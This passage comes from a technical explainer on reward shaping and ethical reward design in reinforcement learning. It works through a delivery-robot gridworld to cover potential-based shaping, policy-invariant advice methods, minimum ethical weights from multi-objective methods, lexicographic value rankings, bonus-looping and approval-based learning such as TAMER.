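| −1,000 | −1,001 | 1,020 | 19 | 17 |

The shortcut's total reward is higher by 2 for every value of $p$. The shaping rewards also cancel under discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot loses $0.9p$ on entering and gets $p$ back one step later, which is worth $0.9p$ at the start.

Making the penalty last longer doesn't prevent it from being cancelled either. If the robot's state recorded whether it had ever crossed the cell, the potential could stay at $-p$ for the rest of the run, but it would return to zero on the last step, giving the robot a reward that cancels the penalty. If crossing the cell ended the run, the cell would be a terminal state, so its potential would have to be zero and there would be no penalty.

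A potential-based signal can't even break a tie between optimal policies. In Wu and Lin's room, a tiny ordinary bonus could make the robot prefer the kinder of the shortest routes to the milk, but a potential-based bonus would leave all those routes equally good.

A potential can still speed up learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the agent can then recognise a good action from its immediate reward. For the robot, these values are 19 at the start, 20 in the protected cell and 18 in the first square of the detour. With them as potentials, the reward for the first step is $-1 + 20 - 19 = 0$ on the shortcut and $-1 + 18 - 19 = -2$ on the detour. The 2-point difference appears on the first step, so the robot learns to cross the protected cell sooner.

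An ethical potential can speed up learning in the same way when the task reward already favours the ethical act. Suppose the owner of the protected cell fines the robot 5 when it reaches the goal by the shortcut. The shortcut is now worth 14 and the detour 17, but the robot isn't fined until the end of the run. A potential of −5 on the cell penalises the robot as soon as it enters, and the refund on leaving cancels the fine at the goal, so the shortcut is still worth 14. Without the fine, the potential could not make the detour the better route.

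### What "necessary" means here

The second half of the theorem says that for any shaping reward without a potential, there is some task whose optimal policy it changes, though it may leave the optimal policy unchanged in other tasks. A rough version of the argument, without discounting, goes as follows. If a shaping reward has no potential, two routes between the same pair of states must earn different shaping totals. (If all such routes earned the same, the total collected from a fixed starting state could serve as the potential.) Call the difference $d$, and choose a task reward that makes the route with the lower shaping total better by $d/2$. That route is the best without shaping, but with shaping it is worse than the other route by $d/2$.

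A flat penalty of 1 for entering the protected cell shows the difference between the two readings. No potential function can produce this penalty, because the shortcut incurs it and the detour doesn't, although both start and end in the same place. Yet the robot still takes the shortcut, which scores 1 point more than the detour even after the penalty. In another building, where the detour was only half a point worse before the penalty, the same penalty would make the robot take the detour.

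The theorem covers designers who know nothing about how the world works, but real designers usually know something, such as where the walls are. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that even if a designer knows which transitions are possible, potential-based shaping can still be the only form that preserves the optimal policies in every world consistent with that knowledge. This holds when the map of possible transitions meets certain conditions. A designer who knows the whole task has more options. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) characterise all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and these include more than the potential-based ones. For the robot, they include small penalties that later rewards don't offset.

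### Potentials as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One receives the potential-based shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but each of its starting Q-values is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, because the extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that the first learner receives as reward is already present in the second learner's estimates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as $\varepsilon$-greedy and Boltzmann exploration do.

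A potential of $-p$ on the protected cell is therefore equivalent to an initial belief that everything the robot can do from that cell is worth $p$ less. The robot corrects this belief with experience. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so each crossing closes a tenth of the gap between the robot's estimate of the final step and its true value of 20. The shortcut looks better than the detour once this estimate passes 18, which takes at least 22 crossings if the estimate starts at zero. With $p = 100$ it takes at least 39 crossings, and making the penalty a hundred times larger only about doubles that, to at least 81.

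If the robot stops exploring before then, it may settle permanently on the detour. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting values are too low can take a very long time to find its goal. So a large ethical potential could appear to work in an experiment that stops early, even though the optimal policy is still to cross the cell.

### Potentials on actions and potentials that change

A potential on states can't refer to particular actions, although ethical advice usually does. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method to potentials on pairs of state and action, with the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The sum still telescopes, but the amount left over is now $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions in the same state. The agent has to add it back before choosing:

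$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big(Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the move from the start square into the protected cell has a potential of 3 and every other pair has 0. The shaping reward subtracts 3 when the robot makes this move as its first step, so the shortcut's Q-value is 16 and the detour's is 17. If the robot picks the action with the higher Q-value, it takes the detour. The rule adds the 3 back when the robot chooses an action, rather than in the reward, so a robot that follows it takes the shortcut. Without this correction, the shaping reward would be an ordinary penalty, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

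Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

$$H_t(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The amount subtracted when the robot enters a state then cancels the amount added back when it leaves at the next step. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in a survey of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that the potentials can come from any source, including human feedback. If people's disapproval only changed a potential, the shortcut would therefore remain optimal however often they disapproved.

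Mixing old and new potentials breaks the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This can happen when an agent stores past transitions and learns from them again later, as many do. Suppose the potential of the protected cell was −5 when the robot crossed it and has since fallen to −8. If the program recomputes the penalty for entering but keeps the old reward for leaving, the robot loses 8 and gets only 5 back. The shortcut's total reward is then 16, and the detour scores higher only because of this error. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mistake from recomputing both amounts with the current potential. Recomputing both restores the ordinary guarantee for that potential, although the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential is revised.

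### Turning any advice into a potential

People tend to give advice as rewards for actions, and translating these rewards into potentials by hand can lose the information they carry. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. An expert wants to encourage one action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the shaping reward on the first step is $1 - 1 = 0$ without discounting, so the agent gets no encouragement for that step.

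Their solution, dynamic potential-based advice, has the agent learn the potential while it learns the task. Let $R^\dagger(s,a)$ be the expert's reward. The agent learns a second table of values, $\Phi(s,a)$, using $-R^\dagger$ as its reward. Once these values settle, they satisfy

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

Rearranging this shows that the expected shaping reward, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')] - \Phi(s,a)$, equals $R^\dagger(s,a)$. On average, the agent receives the expert's reward as a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount left over after telescoping was the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$. If every potential started at zero, nothing would need to be added back, and the agent could take the action with the highest Q-value.

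One test of the method used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with advice that rewarded every move right or down towards the goal. An agent that received the advice as a plain extra reward got worse over time, because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that used the new method learned significantly faster than one without advice.

However, a shaping reward can't both match any reward the expert chooses and leave the optimal policy unchanged, because some rewards change the optimal policy, such as a flat penalty of 3 on the protected cell. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. Summing the shaping reward from time $t$ onwards leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the negative of the potential at that time, and not $-\Phi_0(s,a)$. Setting the initial potential to zero therefore removes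 the leftover term only for the first action the agent ever takes.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded every move away from the goal. An agent using dynamic potential-based advice never settled on the best route, even when they increased its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. An agent that added the current potential back before each choice did find the best route. But when the advice was good, this corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential it added back was more negative than the earlier potentials it had received in its rewards, which discouraged the moves the expert recommended.

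### Advice that expires

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with a simpler one, policy invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns $\Phi$ separately from the negated advice. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero. (This $C$ is not the confidence level in Wu and Lin's formula.) Like policy shaping, the method changes how the agent chooses actions and does not change the reward. It found the best route even with bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than the agent that had none.

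Suppose a person gives the robot a penalty of 3 for entering the protected cell. If the robot already has accurate values, the first step of the shortcut scores $19 - 3\xi$ against 17 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour while $\xi$ is above two thirds. With $C = 50$, it takes the detour for 17 episodes and crosses the protected cell from the 18th onwards.

The rate of decay matters. Behboudian and colleagues got the best results on the small grid with $C = 50$ for good advice and $C = 5$ for bad. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer would have to know the quality of the advice in advance to choose $C$ well. In the simplest of their three alternatives, the agent follows either the expert or its own policy in each episode, with equal probability. Once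 the expert's average return falls below its own, the agent drops the expert permanently. An expert who always recommended the detour would average 17, and a robot that had learned the shortcut would soon average more and drop the expert.

### Preserving the optimum without a potential

Policy invariant explicit shaping stops using the advice before training ends. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a shaping reward for as long as necessary. They studied intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring unfamiliar states, and ran their tests on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely scores any points without an exploration bonus. They found that existing methods for preserving the optimal policy, including explicit shaping, did no better there than the bonus alone.

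Their condition compares values instead of restricting the form of the reward. Let $Q_R$ and $V_R$ be the values computed from the task reward, and $Q_H$ and $V_H$ the corresponding totals of the shaping reward, assuming in each case that the agent follows a task-optimal policy afterwards. The set of optimal policies stays the same if two things hold in every state and at every time. All task-optimal policies must have the same combined value $V_R + V_H$, and every action $\bar a$ that is not optimal for the task must satisfy

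$$Q_R(s,\bar a) + Q_H(s,\bar a) < V_R(s) + V_H(s)$$

Rearranging gives $Q_H(s,\bar a) - V_H(s) < V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\bar a)$, so any advantage that an inferior action gains from the shaping reward must be smaller than its disadvantage under the task reward. At the robot's start square, the detour's disadvantage is 2, so an unrefunded penalty on the protected cell satisfies this inequality if it is below 2. Forbes and colleagues prove that some shaping rewards meet their conditions even though no potential of the kind used in earlier methods can produce them.

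The method estimates these values during training and corrects the shaping reward whenever it would break the conditions. With a penalty of 3 on the protected cell, the ideal version of the correction keeps the penalty but subtracts slightly more than 1 from the first step of the detour. The shortcut is then worth 16 and the detour slightly less than 16, so the method preserves the optimal policy by penalizing the robot for taking the ethical route.

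In Montezuma's Revenge, the corrected bonus did better than the plain exploration bonus. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the agent has to rely on its own estimates of the values. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes the training algorithm reaches stable policies.

Bahrpeyma concludes that most results on reward shaping show when it is harmless, and few show when it helps. His survey covers work up to August 2026 and isn't meant to be exhaustive. The theorems describe the optimal policy of a reward function, but give little information about how a neural network learns when its rewards keep changing. Bahrpeyma also cites an experiment in which adding a constant to every potential improved learning, although in theory it should have made no difference. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy applies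 to a larger problem that includes the agent's internal state, and doesn't necessarily hold for the original task.

### Why ethics shaping usually wants the opposite

In all this work, researchers train the agent on the task reward plus a shaping reward, then evaluate it on the task reward alone. Behboudian and colleagues call advice "good" if it can be expected to speed up learning, for example because it rewards optimal actions more often than others. By that definition, telling the robot to take the detour is bad advice, and an agent trained with a successful method eventually ignores it.

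The standard makes sense when the adviser is less reliable than the task reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a small vision language model (one that takes images and text as input) to compare pairs of images from a robot's task and pick the one closer to the goal. They train a potential on these choices. The model makes mistakes, but because it affects only the potential, they can reduce the gain in learning speed without making the optimal policy worse. A small model is therefore enough, whereas a method that learned the whole reward from such choices would need more accurate choices.

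If the model scored ethics instead of progress, the same guarantee would keep its errors, such as a high score for a theft, from changing what the robot finally does, but it would do the same to its correct scores. A designer can't block only the errors, because the theorem applies to all potentials, regardless of who supplied them or why.

In ethics shaping, the task reward is usually the unreliable part. It scores deliveries correctly but doesn't account for protected cells, so the ethical signal must be able to change which policy is optimal. The shaping reward therefore has to fall outside the potential-based class and be large enough to outweigh the shortcut's 2-point lead.

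## When a shaping reward changes the optimal policy

The simplest shaping reward that can change the robot's route is a penalty that no later shaping reward cancels. Suppose the ethical reward is −1 for entering the protected cell and 0 for every other move, and the designer multiplies it by a weight $w$ before adding it to the task reward. The shortcut then returns $19 - w$ and the detour returns 17, so the detour is better when $w > 2$. At $w = 2$ the routes tie, and an optimal robot may take either.

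If the robot takes the shortcut through the cell with probability $q$, its expected return is $17 + q(2 - w)$. This rises with $q$ when $w$ is below 2 and falls when $w$ is above 2, so the best policy is to cross every time in the first case and never to cross in the second.

Discounting raises the threshold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut's return is 5.1 higher than the detour's, mainly because the detour delays the reward of 20 by two steps. The penalty comes on the robot's first step and is not discounted, so the weight has to exceed 5.1.

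### The minimum ethical weight

The same comparison works for any task. Every policy $\pi$ has a task value $V_0^{\pi}$, its expected return from the task reward, and an ethical value $V_e^{\pi}$, its expected return from the ethical reward. With shaping, the policy is worth $V_0^{\pi} + wV_e^{\pi}$. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy has a higher ethical value. Let $\pi^*$ be the ethical policy with the highest task value, and let $\rho$ be any unethical policy. Then $\pi^*$ beats $\rho$ when

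$$V_0^{\pi^*} + wV_e^{\pi^*} > V_0^{\rho} + wV_e^{\rho}$$

The unethical policy has the lower ethical value, so rearranging gives

$$w > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{\pi^*}}{V_e^{\pi^*} - V_e^{\rho}}$$

The numerator is the task reward that the unethical policy gains, and the denominator is how much worse it is ethically. The minimum ethical weight is the largest value of this fraction over all unethical policies. For the robot, it is $(19 - 17)/(0 - (-1)) = 2$. In Wu and Lin's room with the milk, the minimum ethical weight is zero if one of the shortest routes is also the most ethical.

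The weight also has to work from every square where the robot might start. If avoiding the protected cell took nine extra steps from one of those squares, the minimum weight would be 9, although 2 is enough from the original start square.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the minimum ethical weight is finite in any decision process with finitely many states and actions, as long as an ethical policy exists. For a fixed reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so it is enough to check the deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. Each gives a finite bound on the weight, and a finite list of bounds has a largest member. The list can be long, though, since even a ten-by-ten grid with four moves has $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, about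 $10^{60}$.

When the agent has a continuous range of choices, there may be no finite weight large enough to prevent harm. Suppose the robot can cut across the protected cell's corner to any depth $x$ between 0 and 1, gaining $2\sqrt{x}$ in task reward and doing harm $x$. The ratio of reward to harm is then $2/\sqrt{x}$, which grows without limit as $x$ shrinks, so at any weight $w$ a small enough intrusion increases the total reward. At $w = 10$, the best policy cuts to a depth of 0.01.

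The proof also assumes that the ethical reward stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't cover Wu and Lin's penalty, which shrinks as the agent improves.

### Computing the weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the design problem into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into numbers, and ethical embedding combines those numbers with the task reward. Their guarantee applies to the second step, assuming the first is already done.

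The ethical reward has two parts. A normative reward, never positive, punishes breaking a norm, and an evaluative reward, never negative, rewards praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy achieves the highest possible total on each part separately. The goal is for the agent to learn an ethical-optimal policy, which is an ethical policy that earns the most task reward any ethical policy can earn. For the robot, walking the detour is ethical-optimal, but if it walks two laps of the start area first, its policy is still ethical and earns less task reward.

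The penalty for breaking a norm and the reward for praiseworthy acts can conflict. If someone who needs help is sitting in the protected cell, the robot has to break the norm to help them, so no policy is best on both counts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an ethical policy exists, citing the principle that "ought" implies "can". Without that assumption the theorem doesn't apply, and because the method adds the penalty and the reward together, the robot's choice would depend on which one the designer made larger.

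To find the weight, they use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up at once. Each policy then has a pair of values, one for the task and one for ethics, and the algorithm works on these pairs:

1. Compute the pairs that are best for at least one positive ethical weight. Together they form the partial convex hull. Convex Hull Value Iteration, an existing algorithm, does this by updating each state's values from those of the next states, as ordinary value iteration does, but it stores a set of pairs for each state.
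2. Pick the pair with the highest ethical value, which belongs to the ethical-optimal policy, and the pair with the second highest.
3. Find the weight at which these two pairs have the same weighted sum, and choose a weight slightly above it. With several starting states, choose one that works for all of them.
4. Give the agent an ordinary single-reward problem whose reward is the task reward plus the weighted ethical reward.

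The robot's hull contains $(19, -1)$ for the shortcut and $(17, 0)$ for the detour, and their weighted sums are equal at $w = 2$. If the hull has more pairs, the minimum weight still depends only on the two with the highest ethical value. Each extra unit of ethical value requires giving up more task reward than the one before, so the last step up the hull needs the largest weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Public Civility Game, in which two agents start side by side on a small grid and head for their own goals. Rubbish blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can push it aside, possibly hitting the other agent, or push it into a wastebasket. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for any other step. Its ethical reward is −10 for hitting the other agent with the rubbish and 10 for putting the rubbish in a wastebasket. The other agent always walks forward,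 except that it stands still on the first step with probability one half. With a discount factor of 0.7, the hull has three policies.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Pushes the rubbish to a basket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

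Moving from the first policy to the second lowers task value by 3.24 and raises ethical value by 6.2, a loss of 0.52 in task value per unit of ethical value gained. Moving from the second to the third lowers task value by 0.84 and raises ethical value by 1.2, a loss of 0.7 per unit. With a weight of 0.71, an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to take the rubbish to the basket, and its values settled at the predicted 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

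The result confirms the arithmetic in a very small world. Choosing the smallest possible weight leaves almost no margin. At 0.71, by the published figures, the basket policy is worth 2.294 and the second policy 2.282. If all the task rewards rose by about 1.5 per cent, the second policy would be as good. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight in order to disturb the agent's training as little as possible, but a designer who is unsure of the task reward has a reason to go well above it.

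The number 0.7 also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same game with ethical rewards of 1 instead of 10, which raises the minimum weight to 7. The paper still gives the weight as 0.71 when describing the training run, apparently a leftover from the earlier version. With rewards of 1, that weight would make throwing the rubbish aside optimal.

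Computing the hull also requires the transition probabilities and both rewards, and takes longer than solving the problem once with a single reward. A designer who can do this already has the ethical-optimal policy and could use it directly. A rough bound is often more practical. In a grid where moves always succeed, suppose the designer knows only that some ethical route takes at most 30 steps. That route returns at least −9 and no run returns more than 20, so a penalty of 30 for each crossing is enough.

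*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same theorem with a single ethical reward. Its agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and another for complying with norms, then combines them using the weight. Later work also covers several learning agents. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar), agents in a version of the Gathering Game learned to make up for inequalities between them. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaced the exact computation with an approximate one for several agents. This doesn't by itself prove that the weight is large enough, so the designer has to check what the trained agents do.

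### Bonuses that can be collected twice

A bonus for doing the right thing can be a problem if the agent can repeat the action, because it may keep doing so just to collect the bonus. A penalty only discourages the agent from doing something wrong.

Suppose a person who needs help is sitting one cell off the detour. Going over and coming back adds two steps and lowers the return by 2, so the bonus for helping must exceed 2 for the robot to gain from the trip. With a bonus of 3, one visit raises the detour's return from 17 to 18. Each further visit adds 1 more, so ten visits bring it to 27. Without discounting, the robot can always increase its return by going back once more, so it has no reason to reach its goal.

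No choice of bonus fixes this. If the state is only the robot's position, a deterministic policy makes the same choice whenever the robot stands on the path next to the person, so the robot turns aside every time or never. Discounting doesn't help. Suppose the person sits next to the first square of the detour and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going straight on from there is worth 14.3, and looping forever with a bonus $b$ is worth $(b - 1.9)/0.19$. Looping becomes better than leaving when $b$ passes about 4.6, and a single visit becomes worthwhile at the same value.

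The state has to record whether the robot has already helped, so that the bonus applies only to the first visit. The detour with one visit then returns $15 + b$, and any $b$ above 2 makes the robot help once and carry on. A potential-based bonus would also remove the loop, but it would give the robot no reason to help.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't protect against the loop. They define the ethical policy as one that collects as much evaluative reward as possible, so if the reward can be collected repeatedly, the ethical policy is to loop forever, and a large enough weight guarantees that the agent will do so. The definition works in the Public Civility Game because the state includes the position of the rubbish. Even there, the reward as written gives 10 for any push that ends with the rubbish in a basket. If the program allows pushes when no rubbish is in front of the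 agent, the agent could keep pushing after the rubbish is in the basket and collect 10 each time. This evidently didn't happen, because the reported ethical value of 2.4 matches a single reward of 10 on the fifth step ($10 \times 0.7^4$).

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist learned the same kind of loop in 1998, riding in circles. The incentive to loop can be large. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid experiment, advice gave an extra reward of 1 for each move right or down. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns about 50, while walking straight to the goal earns about 32 from advice plus the discounted reward for arriving. Human praise could easily create such loops, since people tend to praise more than they criticise.

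In another of their experiments, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for as long as possible, and it got a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Looping did less harm here, because staying in a loop helped the agent keep going. However, an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonuses, so perfect balance was no longer optimal. A bonus for helping people can have the same effect. A supermarket robot rewarded whenever it helps someone who has slipped has no reason to mop the wet floor, and if mopping takes time, it has a reason to leave the floor wet.

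### A weight is a price

A weighted sum turns the two objectives into one reward, so any standard learning algorithm can handle the problem. Once the weight is above the minimum, the task reward still determines which of the ethical policies the agent prefers. However, the sum can't produce every possible compromise. If a third route had a task value of 17.8 and an ethical value of −0.5, no weight would make it the best of the three, since the shortcut is best at weights below 2 and the detour is best at weights above 2. This limit doesn't matter to a designer who wants full compliance, because a large enough weight always makes the ethical-optimal policy the best.

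The main objection is that a finite penalty deters the act only while the gain from it is smaller. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for crossing the protected cell at 3, above the minimum. If each step later subtracts 2 from the return instead of 1, the shortcut returns 18 before the penalty and 15 after it, while the detour returns 14, so the robot crosses. It also crosses if each step still subtracts 1 but the detour closes and the only other way round takes ten steps, because that route returns 11 and the shortcut returns 16 after the penalty. Raising the reward for arriving makes no difference without discounting, since both routes earn it. But if only the shortcut can meet a deadline, the robot earns that reward only by crossing, and a large enough reward will outweigh any penalty the designer set earlier.

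Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the task reward strongly affects what an agent with linearly weighted rewards learns. They consider this problem especially serious when the agent must fully satisfy an ethical requirement, such as a robot sent to buy something that must never steal it.

It can be acceptable for the task reward to outweigh the ethical penalty. If the robot is carrying medicine to someone in danger, many people would want it to cross the cell. But when the two rewards are simply added, the robot treats an urgent medical delivery and an expensive parcel alike if their task rewards are the same. To distinguish them, the designer would have to put the patient's need into the ethical reward, so that only moral reasons could outweigh the penalty.

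One option is to recompute the weight whenever the task changes. This works if somebody notices the change before the robot acts and the agent can be retrained in time. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) offer a more flexible approach. Their system keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and interactively adjusts a trained agent to people's preferences, without computing a separate policy for each weight. They report that it worked in a simulated delivery task and an emergency task where norms conflict, though a person still has to take part in the adjustment.

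Another option is to keep the rewards separate. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a vector of rewards so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit, and Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend multi-objective methods as a tool for handling plural values. With a vector, the shortcut has a value of $(19, -1)$ and the detour $(17, 0)$. Each route is better on one reward, so someone has to add a weight, a limit or a ranking to choose between them.

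### Ranking ethics above the task

A strict (lexicographic) ranking compares policies on ethics first and uses the task reward only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can make up for worse ethics. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several moral values ranked in order, with the agent's own goal never ranked first. They proved that for any such ranking in a finite decision process, some set of finite weights gives the same optimal policies. If the environment changes so that the task rewards are larger, those weights may no longer give the same policies as the ranking, which still puts ethics first.

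Their algorithm finds the weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. It requires the ethical policy to score higher than every other policy on the hull by a small margin, and chooses the smallest weights that allow this. They tested it on a simulated car, with pedestrian safety ranked first, comfort second and reaching the destination third. The policy that optimised only for arriving earned 10 on the task, with penalties of 20 and 7.5 for the other two values. The ethical policy earned 6 with no penalties, and a Q-learning agent learned it.

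If the computed weights are in the same order as the rewards, they were 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety got a smaller weight than comfort even though it ranked higher. This is consistent with the ranking because the car could avoid both kinds of penalty, so each weight only had to be large enough to make avoiding them worthwhile. A reader therefore can't tell from the weights which value matters more.

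The time needed to compute the hull rises quickly with the number of values. In a synthetic grid with seven positions per dimension, it took about 6 seconds with four objectives, 49 seconds with five and 4.8 hours with seven, while the other steps took milliseconds. If people change the ranking, only those quick steps have to be repeated, but a change to the task reward means computing the hull again. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), the latest version, reports that what counts as ethical behaviour for the car depends on the ranking, so the guarantee also depends on a ranking that somebody has to choose.

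Strict ranking also handles small risks badly. Suppose crossing the protected cell does harm one time in a thousand. The shortcut's ethical value is then −0.001, and the minimum ethical weight is 2,000. A robot that ranks ethics first would take a detour of any length to avoid this risk. Ordinary squares carry risk too, since the robot might bump into somebody. If it can stay at the start square without any risk, staying there is its only ethical policy, so it never delivers anything.

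A designer can avoid this by setting a limit on expected harm and letting the robot maximise task reward within it, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that these processes can't express a ranking between objectives, but here that is an advantage, because the robot can accept a negligible risk and do its job. The designer has to decide how much risk is negligible, and the robot will take all the risk the limit allows whenever doing so earns more task reward.

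A high weight or a strict ranking also amplifies mistakes in the ethical reward. Suppose people's feedback wrongly gives one harmless square on the detour an ethical reward of −0.1. With a weight of 30, the robot loses 3 units of reward for entering the square, so it will walk two extra steps to avoid it. With a strict ranking, it would walk any number of extra steps to avoid it.

### Norms that depend on the past

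Some norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot may cross the protected cell only if it has first asked the owner, which takes one step. Crossing without asking returns 19 but breaks the norm. Asking and then crossing returns 18, and the detour returns 17, so the robot should ask and then cross.

If the state is only the robot's position, the reward for entering the cell can't depend on whether the robot asked. The designer must either penalise every crossing, so the robot takes the detour unnecessarily, or penalise none, so it crosses without asking. Changing the ethical weight doesn't fix this, because the ethical reward itself is wrong. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has asked lets the designer penalise only the crossings made without permission. The minimum ethical weight then falls to 1, because the best ethical policy is now only 1 point worse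 than the unethical one.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had argued that agents should combine reinforcement learning with explicit, logical representations of norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reply that norms can go directly into the ethical reward. The agent gets −1 for taking a prohibited action or for failing to take an obligatory one that is available. This makes the norms explicit, but the penalty depends only on the current state and action, so a norm about the past still requires expanding the state to include the relevant history.

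Enlarging the state works for any norm that depends on a fixed number of facts, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states the human data has to cover, as with the crying babies. The designer also has to know in advance which facts matter, and this brings back some of the work of listing ethical cases that ethics shaping was supposed to avoid.

Other norms need a memory with no fixed size. To treat two customers equally over its working life, a robot has to track how many more times it has served one than the other, and that number can grow without limit. The decision process then has infinitely many states, so the proof that a finite weight exists no longer applies. The designer can cap the count, for example at ten, but a robot that has reached the cap would not record any further unfairness.

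## What a person's approval tells the agent

A designer can calculate the minimum ethical weight only after someone has expressed the ethical reward in numbers. If the numbers come from a person who watches the agent and says "good" or "bad", the designer also has to decide what those words mean. Adding them to the task reward treats them as rewards whose total the agent should maximise. Researchers have also read approval as an estimate of how well an action will turn out, a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, or a label for the right action.

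Each reading has its own learning rule, and a small example shows how the rules differ. A person says "good" whenever the robot turns away from the protected cell onto the detour. Eventually the robot always takes the detour, and the person stops commenting. For simplicity, assume the robot chooses only between its two routes.

### Approval as a reward

If approval is a reward, the robot adds it to the task reward before updating its Q-values. With SARSA, the rule is

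$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + h + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $h$ is the number attached to the person's comment and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose "good" counts as 3 and silence as 0. Praise then raises the first step of the detour from 17 to 20, which beats the shortcut's 19.

Once the person stops commenting, the estimate drifts back towards 17, because each silent trip brings a lower reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 18.97 after four silent trips, and the robot goes back to crossing the protected cell. To keep the average above 19, the person would have to praise more than two thirds of the trips for as long as the robot works. The robot could also earn more praise by stepping back to the start and turning away again, as with any bonus it can collect more than once.

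### Approval as an estimate of long-run worth

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework in which an agent predicts a person's approval of an action but does not add up approval over time. A task reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. In chess, for example, every move before the last typically earns 0. A person watching the game has a view of where a move will lead and can comment on it within seconds. Knox and Stone therefore treat each comment as a full verdict on the action, including the action's later effects.

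The agent learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of what the person would say about each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, with one number for each state and action, the rule is

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\big[h - \hat H(s,a)\big] \;\text{ if } h \neq 0, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

The condition $h \neq 0$ determines what the robot does in the test case. Knox and Stone skip the update when the person is silent ($h = 0$), because the person may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied with the training. The robot's prediction for the detour therefore keeps the value it had after the praise, and the robot continues to turn away from the cell.

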